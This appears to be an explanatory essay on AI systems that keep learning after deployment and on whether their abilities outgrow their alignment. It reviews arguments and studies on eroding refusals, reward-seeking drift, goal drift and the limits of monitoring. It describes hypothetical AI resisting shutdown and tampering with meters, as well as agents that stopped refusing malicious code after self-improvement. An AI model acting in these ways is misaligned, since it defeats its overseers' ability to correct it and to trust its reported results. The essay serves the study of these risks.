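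But someone or something has to recognise the good techniques. Suppose one session in 1,000 produces an idea that looks just as promising but is wrong. The service then has 100 good ideas and 100,000 bad ones each day. A check that passes every good idea and 1 per cent of the bad ones lets through 100 good and 1,000 bad, so about ten in every eleven accepted ideas are wrong. If the check passes only one bad idea in 100,000, about 99 per cent of the accepted ideas are good. Tests of computer code and formal proofs can sometimes be that strict, but reviews of business plans cannot. Pooling should therefore bring the fastest gains where checking is easy and reliable, while elsewhere it could spread mistakes to every copy just as quickly.

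In the experiment by Lenton and colleagues, pooling four users' work helped no more than pooling two users' work, which weakly suggests diminishing returns. But the experiment used one small model and artificial puzzles, so it is a poor guide to a service with millions of users. Confidentiality would also limit what the developers of such a service could share.

Slow experiments impose another limit. One commenter in the debate imagined a person who takes a week to choose an experiment that has a 50 per cent chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour and has a 75 per cent chance. The experiment itself takes three weeks. Per day, the AI's success rate is

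(0.75 / 21) ÷ (0.50 / 28) = 2

times the person's, ignoring the AI's hour. In the commenter's example the AI does 40 to 80 hours of work in one hour and chooses better, but it gets results only twice as fast. This limit would matter much less for work that happens entirely on a computer and takes minutes to test.

Pope accepts that AI could also improve quickly by contributing to AI research or by seeking out new training data. Pooled experience would be a form of the second. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, confined to the fields where the system has gathered data. Byrnes rejects the idea that the amount of new data determines how fast progress happens. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and published papers contain a great deal that nobody has analysed properly. If Byrnes is right, better judgement could speed up progress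 in many fields at once without a matching rise in new data. The first critic added that a rise from ordinary AI to systems far beyond human ability over a few years would still count as sudden for anyone who had to manage it.

### The measured trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best available score rose fairly steadily between September 2024 and September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That is slightly less than a doubling of the rate, whereas Pope estimates that culture multiplied the human rate by 100,000.

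Over those two years developers lengthened contexts, added memory features and trained models to work through long tasks. None of these changes produced a visible jump, which counts against the idea that every step towards learning in deployment will cause one. It also fits the expectation that developers will adopt new ways of learning while they are only slightly better than the old ones.

The index is much weaker evidence about a system that kept learning after deployment. Each new high comes from a different model, so the line mostly tracks how fast developers improve their systems, which is the outer process in the fourth premise. If a model learned a great deal during six months of work, the index would not show it unless someone tested the model again with its accumulated knowledge. A smooth trend beforehand also isn't strong evidence against sudden improvement. On Pope's account,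 human brains improved steadily until culture took off, so a chart of individual ability would not have predicted this.

A more direct test would be to let one deployed system keep what it learns and give it new problems after one, two, four and eight months. If its gains shrank, it would resemble an animal tradition that levels off. Steady gains would suggest lasting accumulation, and growing gains would be the first real sign of the acceleration that the fourth premise predicts. The continual-learning tests of 2026 ran for tens or hundreds of tasks, too few to distinguish these patterns.

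## Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

A system's skills generalise if they still work in situations unlike those in training, and its alignment generalises if it still pursues what its developers intend in those situations. The fifth premise is that a deployed learner's skills would generalise much further than its alignment. Fast learning alone doesn't imply this, because a system might improve at serving its developers' intentions as quickly as at everything else. Supporting the premise requires a reason why experience would improve abilities but not goals.

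### What the world corrects

Yudkowsky offers a reason in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list for MIRI. When a system holds a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back", because predictions based on that belief fail. He thinks nothing similar happens to a goal that matches the training signal on the cases tested and departs from it elsewhere. Applied to a system that keeps learning, the argument has four steps:

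1. The learner meets situations that training did not include. It has created some of them itself, by finding new methods or building new tools.
2. Some of its beliefs and plans turn out to be wrong. Predictions fail and plans fall short of what the learner was after, so it has both evidence of the mistakes and a reason to fix them.
3. Some of its goals agreed with the developers' goals only in the situations that training covered. In new situations they diverge, but the learner can still succeed by its own standard, so nothing looks like a mistake to it.
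4. Its abilities therefore grow while the mismatch stays.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the second and third steps with two hypothetical examples. In the first, flawed training data has taught a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with 2. In deployment, the model uses this rule while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation works badly, so the model looks for the error and eventually stops relying on the rule. In the second, data meant to teach kindness also rewarded flattery, and the model came to value seeming kind and making people depend on it. The model may notice this about itself, but whether it considers this a flaw depends on what it already values. It might drop the flattery, drop the kindness, or blend them into something new.

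An obvious remedy is to make the model want whatever its developers want it to want. Any mismatch would then be a factual mistake about what the developers want, and their reactions could reveal it. The essay accepts this but argues that developers must first instil that one desire accurately enough for it to dominate the model's other desires. The remedy is still an important exception to the third step, because developers would have to get only one value right instead of many, although that one would have to be very reliable.

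The essay also describes an asymmetry within training itself. Almost any task rewards general ability, even a badly designed one. A team that meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia would still end up with a more knowledgeable model. Training in values has a narrower target. If human raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, gradient descent favours a flatterer over a sincere model. The developers would then be selecting against what they want even before the system met anything new. The essay gives examples but no measurements, so it leaves open how large such mismatches usually are.

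Soares agrees with Yudkowsky that training converges on good thinking but not on good aims. He also makes a stronger claim, that growing ability breaks some kinds of alignment. In his example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains its systems in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape. The training works at first. Later a system becomes able to reason about its situation in general terms and recognises that being shut down would interfere with nearly anything it might want. Its habit of accepting shutdown now conflicts with its plans, and Soares expects the system to abandon the habit.

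Resisting correction goes well beyond an uncorrected mistake, because it requires a system with goals about the long-run state of the world. A system that cared only about finishing today's task in a permitted way would have much less reason to resist. A person can therefore accept Yudkowsky's asymmetry and still doubt that capable systems will resist their developers.

Soares's version is also hard to test in advance. He says that a language model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, because he expects models to get better at such questions whether or not alignment is easy. He points out that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. He concedes that his view is inconvenient because people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical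 until it is too late. But if his forecast treats most early evidence as neutral, that evidence can't give it much support either.

The second step is weaker in fields such as law and economics. Byrnes points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that these fields have no equivalent of a proof checker. Capabilities would therefore pull ahead of alignment soonest in engineering and other work where failures show up quickly.

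### Learning that the training signal never tested

Gradient descent affects a system's goals only through the system's behaviour. Suppose two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give a network different goals but identical behaviour in every training situation. Then

L(θ₁) = L(θ₂),

where L is the training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This is true of any network, whether or not it learns after training.

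An inner learner makes the problem worse because its behaviour depends on what it has learned so far as well as on its situation. If a system's knowledge never changes, developers can test it in as many situations as they like. But an inner learner's knowledge keeps changing, and training tests its behaviour only with the knowledge it acquires within a training episode. If no episode lasts longer than a day's work, training never tests what the system does with a year's knowledge, even in situations that look familiar.

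A company might ask an AI agent to reduce its energy bill. On the first day, the agent knows only how to switch off idle equipment and look for cheaper tariffs. It would do the same things whether its goal was to use less energy or to make the reported figure fall. After some months, it has learned how the meters work and how to alter their readings. The request hasn't changed, but which goal the agent has now affects what it does.

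Training can still correct misbehaviour that an agent learns between gradient steps. If the agent tampers with a meter during a training episode and the graders notice, the next step makes tampering less likely. After the last gradient step, only monitoring or further training can deal with such behaviour. Longer training episodes would help because graders could see more of what the agent learns, but they would not cover a deployment that lasted longer than the episodes.

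None of this shows that the system would end up with the wrong goal. When goals produce equal losses, the training signal doesn't favour one over another, but something else about the network may favour the intended one. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 critique of the comparison, made the underlying point without biology: developers can't tell from a low loss how the network achieves it, so they can't safely infer what it will do in new situations without studying it further.

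### Whether people abandoned evolution's goal

Defenders of the premise cite human history as evidence that goals do diverge from what selection favours. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. Even after people became able to reason about genes, they used their intelligence mostly for purposes other than passing them on.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) uses imaginary offers to examine how much people care about fitness. One offer is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that serve your genes better. Another is to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A being that wanted inclusive genetic fitness above all else would accept both. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving children who exchanged their genomes for silicon.

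These examples support the modest claim that people regularly trade fitness for other things. Soares distinguishes this from a more controversial claim, that the future would not be very good if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness. He supports the second claim by arguing that two things that go together in ordinary conditions tend to stop doing so when someone pursues one of them to an extreme.

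Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains that selection gave people many specific adaptations rather than a general desire for fitness. For example, human taste buds suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the book describes the "goal" of genes as making as many copies as possible of a particular molecule. The critique argues that selection favours inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal could easily keep spare copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not give it more descendants. So parents who hope their grandchildren will take after them already want roughly what selection favours, even if they care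 nothing about DNA.

With this correction, people look less misaligned than the book suggests, but they still aren't fitness maximisers. As Byrnes remarks, people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace answer the argument by looking at results instead of motives. In Byrnes's summary, they say humans have been a reproductive success so far. The species has not died out, most people still have some wish for children, and human descendants may one day settle other planets, which no other animal seems likely to do. This refutes the claim that human history shows a complete failure of alignment.

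It is much less informative about the future. In most countries the average woman has fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population stable. If the worldwide average fell to 1.5 and stayed there, each generation would be about 71 per cent the size of the one before, and after ten generations only 3.5 per cent would remain. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that endless population growth once looked just as certain. Biology also does not settle whether people who replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, or copied their minds onto computers, would have achieved fitness or abandoned it.

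### Whether selection had a target at all

Kaj Sotala (2023) attacks the argument's starting point in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. The population has 120 copies of a gene variant for lightness and 80 copies of a variant for darkness. The breeder lets all the palest moths reproduce, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells, the next generation inherits 5,400 light variants and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of each variant is the number of copies passed on for every copy at the start:

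light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for lightness. The fitness figures measure how strong that selection was, and it would be odd to say the breeder wanted fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours also keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Once every surviving competitor is immune, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, and the toxin works again. Sotala concludes that evolution resembles a process that often switches targets, whereas a developer training an image classifier rewards the same thing throughout. An AI should therefore be more likely than a person to keep doing what training selected for.

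Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of modern humans behaving differently from their ancestors. People limited family size by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have tended to have small families, while farmers, who benefit from children's work, have had large ones. Selection seems to have produced people who weigh children against other things, as modern people still do.

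Sotala's argument defeats the version of the evolution analogy in which selection had one fixed aim that humans later abandoned. It only weakens the version that matters for AI, because a developer who wanted a desire's original effects, rather than the desire itself, could still be disappointed. Sotala says that people kept the desires selection gave them, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about taste buds, but the two disagree over whether to call the result success. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* contrasts such desires with abilities. A student whose adrenaline rises in a maths exam, as an ancestor's did at the sight of a tiger, will try to calm down because the reaction gets in the way, but people who enjoy sex without having children mostly see nothing to fix.

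Soares anticipates the objection that evolution can't want anything. He agrees but doesn't find this reassuring, because a powerful AI might conclude from humanity's confused and conflicting wishes that people, too, lack clear goals for it to respect. That possibility is worth guarding against, but it doesn't restore human evolution as evidence about AI training.

A more damaging reply, from *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, is that no genome could reliably make every adult, in every environment, care about something as abstract as genetic fitness. Selection changes genomes, and each brain then develops and learns for itself. If the task was impossible, evolution's failure at it is almost no evidence about gradient descent, which adjusts the trained network directly. Zador's genomic bottleneck supports the paper's argument. A genome has room for a sweetness detector, but it would be hard for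 it to point to a concept that the brain will form only years later, if at all.

Pope reaches the same conclusion by arguing that modern humans are new training runs, not old ones in a new setting. A brain's learning signals don't refer to fitness, so he thinks we should expect a mismatch with fitness and can infer nothing from it about a network whose training signal does refer to what people want. This defeats the analogy for a model with fixed weights and no memory, but it is less effective against the inner learner of the evolutionary argument. If training produced a learning procedure, and each deployed copy then formed some of its goals from its own experience, the copies would also be separate runs on new data. The human example would then be relevant again, as a warning about what one learning procedure can produce in different surroundings.

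Only the weak reading of the historical argument survives, that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only this reading. It adds that evidence from real AI systems should now count for far more than the comparison with evolution, just as someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would look at reports from that war before the average of past wars. The fifth premise must therefore rest mainly on the claim that feedback from the world corrects beliefs but not goals.

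### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge argues that the opposite is likely in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He was responding to an aside in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate answers, and training then pushes the main model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The aside was a conjecture that the reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. Millidge suspects this is true quite broadly, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and he gives five reasons.

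Millidge's first reason is that reward models are easy to build. Developers often make a working one by adding only a small network, or a single layer, to a large model. Language models also judge whether actions are ethical about as well as people do, because they were trained on so much human discussion of values. A critic could answer that the added layer relies on everything the large model knows. But this partly supports Millidge, because it suggests that a system's judgement will improve along with its understanding.

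He next argues that uncertainty does less harm when judging outcomes than when trying to reach them. A system that is unsure whether people would approve of an outcome can assume that they wouldn't and avoid it. There is no such simple rule for an agent that is unsure how to reach an outcome, because it must explore to make progress while avoiding serious mistakes.

The third reason comes from mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Confirming that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, and the gap becomes enormous with longer numbers. Similarly, recognising that a world without malaria would be good is easier than creating one.

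Millidge's last two reasons are about people, and they are weaker than the others. He says that most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and few from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. But readers of Byrnes's review disagreed about whether most people see factory farming as a moral problem at all, which suggests that human judgement about outcomes is less dependable than Millidge supposes. He also says that young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can achieve it. That is knowledge of their own wishes, though, and an aligned AI has to act on somebody else's.

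Preferences can also cover acts that nobody knows how to perform. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A system that had learned this preference would already be against making one when it discovered how. Its alignment would extend further than its abilities, the reverse of what Soares predicts.

Pope also makes an engineering argument, listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability and expecting no advance to ruin any of the techniques. For example, engineers who developed training from human feedback on one kind of language model could use it on a model trained with a better balance of size and data. If they added a system for looking up documents, they might have to adjust some settings but wouldn't have to start again. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal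 structure. He also proposes testing random pairs of techniques and advances, since he had not measured the interference himself.

All eleven advances were changes that people made to the way they build or train models, so we can infer little from them about knowledge that a system gains alone. Pope is more worried about systems that do this by repeatedly refining their own training data, because odd feedback loops could lead them away from human values. He still considers the risk manageable, because he thinks training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances, although he admits that the effects over many rounds are harder to predict.

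Much of the dispute is about the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it. Millidge makes a strong case that capable systems will know what people want. Soares never denied this. His complaint was that a correct answer to a moral question shows what a system knows without showing what motivates it. Millidge himself writes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in agents that act partly from learned habit and partly by planning. He also warns that a system that optimises directly against a reward model may find flaws in it. A reward model that wrongly approves one bad plan in a million is very reliable when plans arrive at random. But a planner that searches through a billion bad plans for one the model approves will have about 1,000 such errors to choose from.

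### Ev and the amount of autonomy

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes tries to reconcile the two positions by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer, a demigod called Ev. Ev sets out 100,000 years ago to create people with high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn within a lifetime and innate drives to guide the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar when hungry. She tests the design in the Africa of the time and adjusts it until people behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

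People take Ozempic to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel, and Adderall to change how they pay attention. Curiosity evolved to make people explore their surroundings, but it now keeps many of them indoors playing video games. These drives all still work, but they lead to different behaviour because people have created options that didn't exist when the drives evolved.

Ev is a better match for AI developers than evolution is, because she has an aim, writes the learning procedure and the rewards, and watches her creations pass their tests. The surprises in her story also need not be disasters. She might be delighted by some of them, depending on details of her aim that never came up while she was designing.

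One reader pointed out that many human priorities had survived the change in people's environment. People still avoid injury, although cars have replaced predators, and societies that took up smoking later turned against it. The reader expected an AI to keep a priority such as not killing people if training had reinforced it strongly enough. This is plausible for simple priorities that training reinforces in many settings, but less reassuring about subtler ones.

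But developers don't have to stay away for 100,000 years, as Ev did. Byrnes thinks the optimists mostly picture people working alongside the system, who can say whether they want a new option used whenever it discovers one. The pessimists picture a system that goes through many rounds of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas without such guidance. Each side may be right about the case it has in mind.

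A rough calculation shows how much the time between checks could matter. Suppose each new option has a chance ε of exposing a harmful difference between the system's goals and its developers'. If n options appear between checks, the chance of at least one such difference is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 1,000, this is about 1 per cent for 10 options, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes that the options are independent and that ε is constant, and neither is likely to be exactly true. It also assumes that people understand what they are checking, which gets harder as the system's ideas become less like their own.

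Byrnes considers three ways things could still go well. One is that people might remain part of every round of discovery, as they are when they use a chatbot as a research assistant. He doubts this will last once systems can make discoveries without them. Another is that a system's good motives might survive long periods of independent learning. A system looking for a factory site would then use its inventiveness to find one, rather than to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. He thinks this would neither go well by default nor be doomed to fail.

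The third possibility is that developers will do what Ev could not and tie the system's motives directly to a learned concept, such as human flourishing. Another reader thought this was a real advantage over the human case, because innate drives respond to crude sensory signals, and concepts carry over to new situations much better than tastes do. Byrnes says only that such plans are not certain to end in human extinction, and he leans towards pessimism. The concept would have to keep its meaning as the system repeatedly developed new ideas, including ideas about itself, and there is no precedent for that.

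He also mentions what he calls a cop-out. People generally accept handing the future to the next generation without knowing what it will value. Developers could likewise give an AI social and moral drives resembling human ones and agree in advance to accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. They would then not count it as a failure if its goals moved far from their original intentions.

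## What continued learning does to trained values

When a government institute tests an AI model before release, it tests the same fixed model that the public will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the result stays valid until the developer's next update, when the institute can test again. A system that learns from its users starts to differ from the tested version on its first day, and each copy changes differently. If the fifth premise is right, these changes will improve the system's abilities more than its alignment. Researchers have begun to check this, mostly by letting an agent learn for a while and then giving it harmful requests or conflicting goals.

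### Testing a system that keeps changing

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning, in which a system stores what it learns in its context, in outside records such as notes, or in its weights. They write the probability that a system gives output y as

p(y | z, x),

where x is the input and z is the system's state, including its context, notes and weights. In a frozen system z never changes. In a learning system it does, so the same x may get a different response next month.

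Testers can't try every state a system could reach as it keeps learning. If a user makes one of ten kinds of request each day, there are 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 days, and each could leave different notes in the system's memory. The monitors that watch a system in use may also work less well as it changes, because developers tune them on the version they released. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, gives training from feedback as an example of a technique that assumes a single unchanging model.

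Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing *trajectories*, the paths along which a system's behaviour changes. Evaluators would put copies of a system through many simulated sessions and pause the learning at intervals to measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do, such as refuse requests or tell the truth. They could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests varying the order in which users disclose things, the breaks between sessions and the memory settings. It cautions that tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would come to trust or depend on a system.

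Forecasting may fail if small differences grow, as they do in the weather. Suppose an error in measuring a system's state doubles every five sessions. An error of 0.1 per cent reaches 100 per cent after about 50 sessions, and measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 17 sessions. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. If one history in 10,000 leads to a harmful pattern, 1,000 simulated histories have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but about 100 in a million users would encounter it. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common either problem is, and they recommend starting with today's systems to find out.

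### Agents that refused less after learning

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of agents before and after applying existing self-improvement methods. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies. The researchers then put these notes in its context and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. In another, an automatic search tried to improve a coding system's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls its model. The weights stayed fixed in both experiments.

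| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After adding a warning to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent with notes went from refusing 159 requests to refusing 87. Of the 73 it did not refuse after learning, 33 counted as successful attacks. A warning to treat its memories as references and make its own decision helped somewhat. Because the experiment compared notes with no notes, we can't tell whether the particular strategies in the notes mattered or whether any prompt full of coding advice would have had a similar effect.

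The workflow result probably has a simpler explanation. The winning workflow generated three answers and used a final step to choose among them, and that step tended to prefer the more detailed answer. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

That is 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent observed. The match is partly luck, since three attempts at the same request aren't independent. But a system can evidently become much less safe even when the model inside it keeps the same tendencies.

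Shao and colleagues also tested changes to the weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems and trains itself to solve them, while a program checks the answers. All the Absolute-Zero models they tested became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually, although the model's problems contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training.

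Some of these were base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, so they had few trained values to lose. Two other cases are more informative. An agent built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained as an assistant, also became less safe after training on tasks in environments that a language model had generated. Another agent, which operates a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it stopped doing both after training itself on tasks of increasing difficulty.

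Agents can also learn unsafe behaviour from user feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained earlier actions and the ratings they had received. In one, a medical agent had learned that users rated reassurance highly, and it advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models tested behaved unsafely 71.8 per cent of the time on average with these memories, and never without them. Reminding the models to think independently reduced the average to 51.4 per cent.

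The researchers had written those memories by hand, so the figures don't measure how often such memories would form naturally. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent accumulated its own memories. It behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60 of 100. It had learned what earned a high rating, but nothing had corrected it where that differed from what the company wanted. This is close to the mechanism Yudkowsky described, though the evidence is one simulation with ten test questions at each check.

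They also found that agents rarely noticed malicious code hidden in software they were about to adopt. Even the best model refused it only 7.3 per cent of the time. This finding is less informative about continued learning, because the models had the weakness before they learned anything. Asking them to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to about 69 per cent for two of them.

### Whether abilities rose at the same time

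The workflow experiment matches the fifth premise most closely, because the researchers chose the final workflow for its coding score. The other methods are also meant to improve performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, an agent with frozen weights had a success rate of 6.4 per cent on 97 tasks. Stored experience raised it to about 10 per cent, and stored instructions raised it to about 17 per cent.

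These gains come from a different agent and different tasks than the 45-point fall in refusals, so although they look small next to it, we can't infer whether ability or safety changes faster. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to measure ability and safety in the same agent at every stage.

Shao and colleagues' findings also don't match the premise, which is that values stay as training left them while new abilities create situations those values don't cover. The coding agent instead stopped refusing requests it had refused before, so its good behaviour had eroded in a familiar situation. Developers could discover this by repeating the original test, but they would have more trouble discovering the failure that the premise predicts, because that test wouldn't include the new situations. The refund case is closer to the premise, since the agent had found a new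 way to succeed, but the experiments are mainly evidence of erosion.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Weight changes can also alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code makes it misaligned in other areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In a milder example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

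In both cases people chose the training material, and emergent misalignment doesn't depend on any gain in ability, so it isn't an example of abilities outgrowing alignment. It matters for continual learning because training a system on a narrow job can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Shao and colleagues emphasise that their own agents, by contrast, learned without deliberately chosen bad examples.

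*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, considers what behaviour continued learning might reward. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but they have less control over the tasks users provide. People rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. An agent that keeps learning in similar jobs might change in similar ways. The post mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

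### Goals that held under pressure

In other experiments, agents kept to their goals over long periods. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its *system prompt* (its standing instructions), either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over several simulated quarters, news reports and emails encouraged the agent to pursue the other goal. Everything the agent learned stayed in its context.

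In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. But when the prompt said that the goal was profit without saying that it was the agent's only goal, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9 for drift on a scale from 0 to 1.

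Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in the other stocks and T is the total. A fund with 80 per cent in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones therefore scores 0.2. Under the original pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero for 30 steps.

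The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across versions of the test. In some versions, models that failed had identified the right goal and invested new money correctly but hadn't sold the old holdings. That looks more like a failure to finish the task than a change of goal.

Arike and colleagues had already found signs that agents imitate their own records. Agents drifted much less when the context was filled with one repeated token than after a long period of pursuing the other goal. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies, although most of the correlations supporting the imitation explanation weren't statistically significant. If that explanation is right, an agent that keeps a record of its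 work may repeat an early mistake because the mistake is in the record.

These goals came from instructions, and Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test goals acquired in training. But they found that messages urging the agent to change course worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. So the agent still had its trained values, and they were strong enough to make it depart from its instructions.

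Drift in these experiments therefore isn't always misalignment in the wider sense. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first while receiving messages that urged it to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would have scored badly for drift but acted more as most people would want.

### Reading, limiting and undoing what a system learns

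The agents that kept their goals all had frozen weights, so we can infer little from these results about agents that retrain themselves. In a frozen model, context and notes can override trained values but can't erase them. If developers deleted the coding agent's notes, it should go back to refusing 99.4 per cent of the malicious requests, as the same model did when tested without notes. It would also lose any useful strategies the notes contained.

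According to the LessWrong post, continual learning is much more dangerous when updates are hard to read and have no limit. Notes in ordinary language are usually easier to inspect than changes to weights. If updates have no limit, a system can become arbitrarily different from the version its developers tested.

Small updates in the same direction add up, so limiting the size of each one isn't enough to keep a system close to the tested version. If each update moves the system one unit further away, 200 updates move it 200 units. If regular retraining also removes a tenth of the distance before each update, the distance never exceeds 10 units, for the same mathematical reason that an animal tradition levels off. The same retraining would also limit useful learning. The post suggests that limited, readable updates may be enough for most jobs, while the hardest research may require unlimited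 changes to the weights. In that case, according to the post, companies would probably keep the most changeable systems for internal use and trusted partners.

A small change in what a system stores can still change its behaviour a lot, as in the refund case. Readable notes also help only if the reader recognises the danger. Someone checking a file of software-repair strategies might not expect it to weaken refusals. The post adds that text is easy to copy, so an agent could spread its learned goals without stealing the model's weights.

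Shao and colleagues recommend making updates reversible by logging every change, testing it before it takes effect and saving versions known to be safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic pauses when a monitor can no longer predict a system's behaviour. Both proposals depend on noticing the problem in time. Restoring an earlier version also wouldn't recover refunds already paid, and if many copies had shared an update, developers would have to find and restore all of them.

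### Whether systems will revise their goals

A system might also change its values by thinking about them. The post describes one form of this, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*. In this process, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person might begin with ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian, who cares chiefly about maximising welfare. This could lead the person to care about animals too, but someone who took reducing suffering to an extreme might conclude that it justified mass murder.

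One objection is that an agent can reflect on how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The post answers that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so the agent will already have the habit of questioning goals. That habit is a weak reason to expect an agent to question its highest goals. It can reject a smaller goal because it doesn't serve a larger one, but it has no larger goal to judge its highest goals by.

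Conflicts between values provide a stronger reason. An agent trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't fully be both, and it may settle them by ranking one above the other. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. New beliefs could also affect an agent's values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, and argued that it therefore makes little sense to care greatly about your future self and not at all about other people.

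An agent with lasting memory could keep any such conclusion and build on it, and shared memory could pass it to other copies. The post expresses hope that better training in a stable character will make dramatic changes less likely, and suggests that developers could repeat some of that training during deployment. Persistent learning would also let developers correct bad behaviour soon after discovering it. If memories are in ordinary language, people could check them, as well as the agent's actions, for changes in its goals. One commenter thought that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than its answers do, because those choices would be harder to fake.
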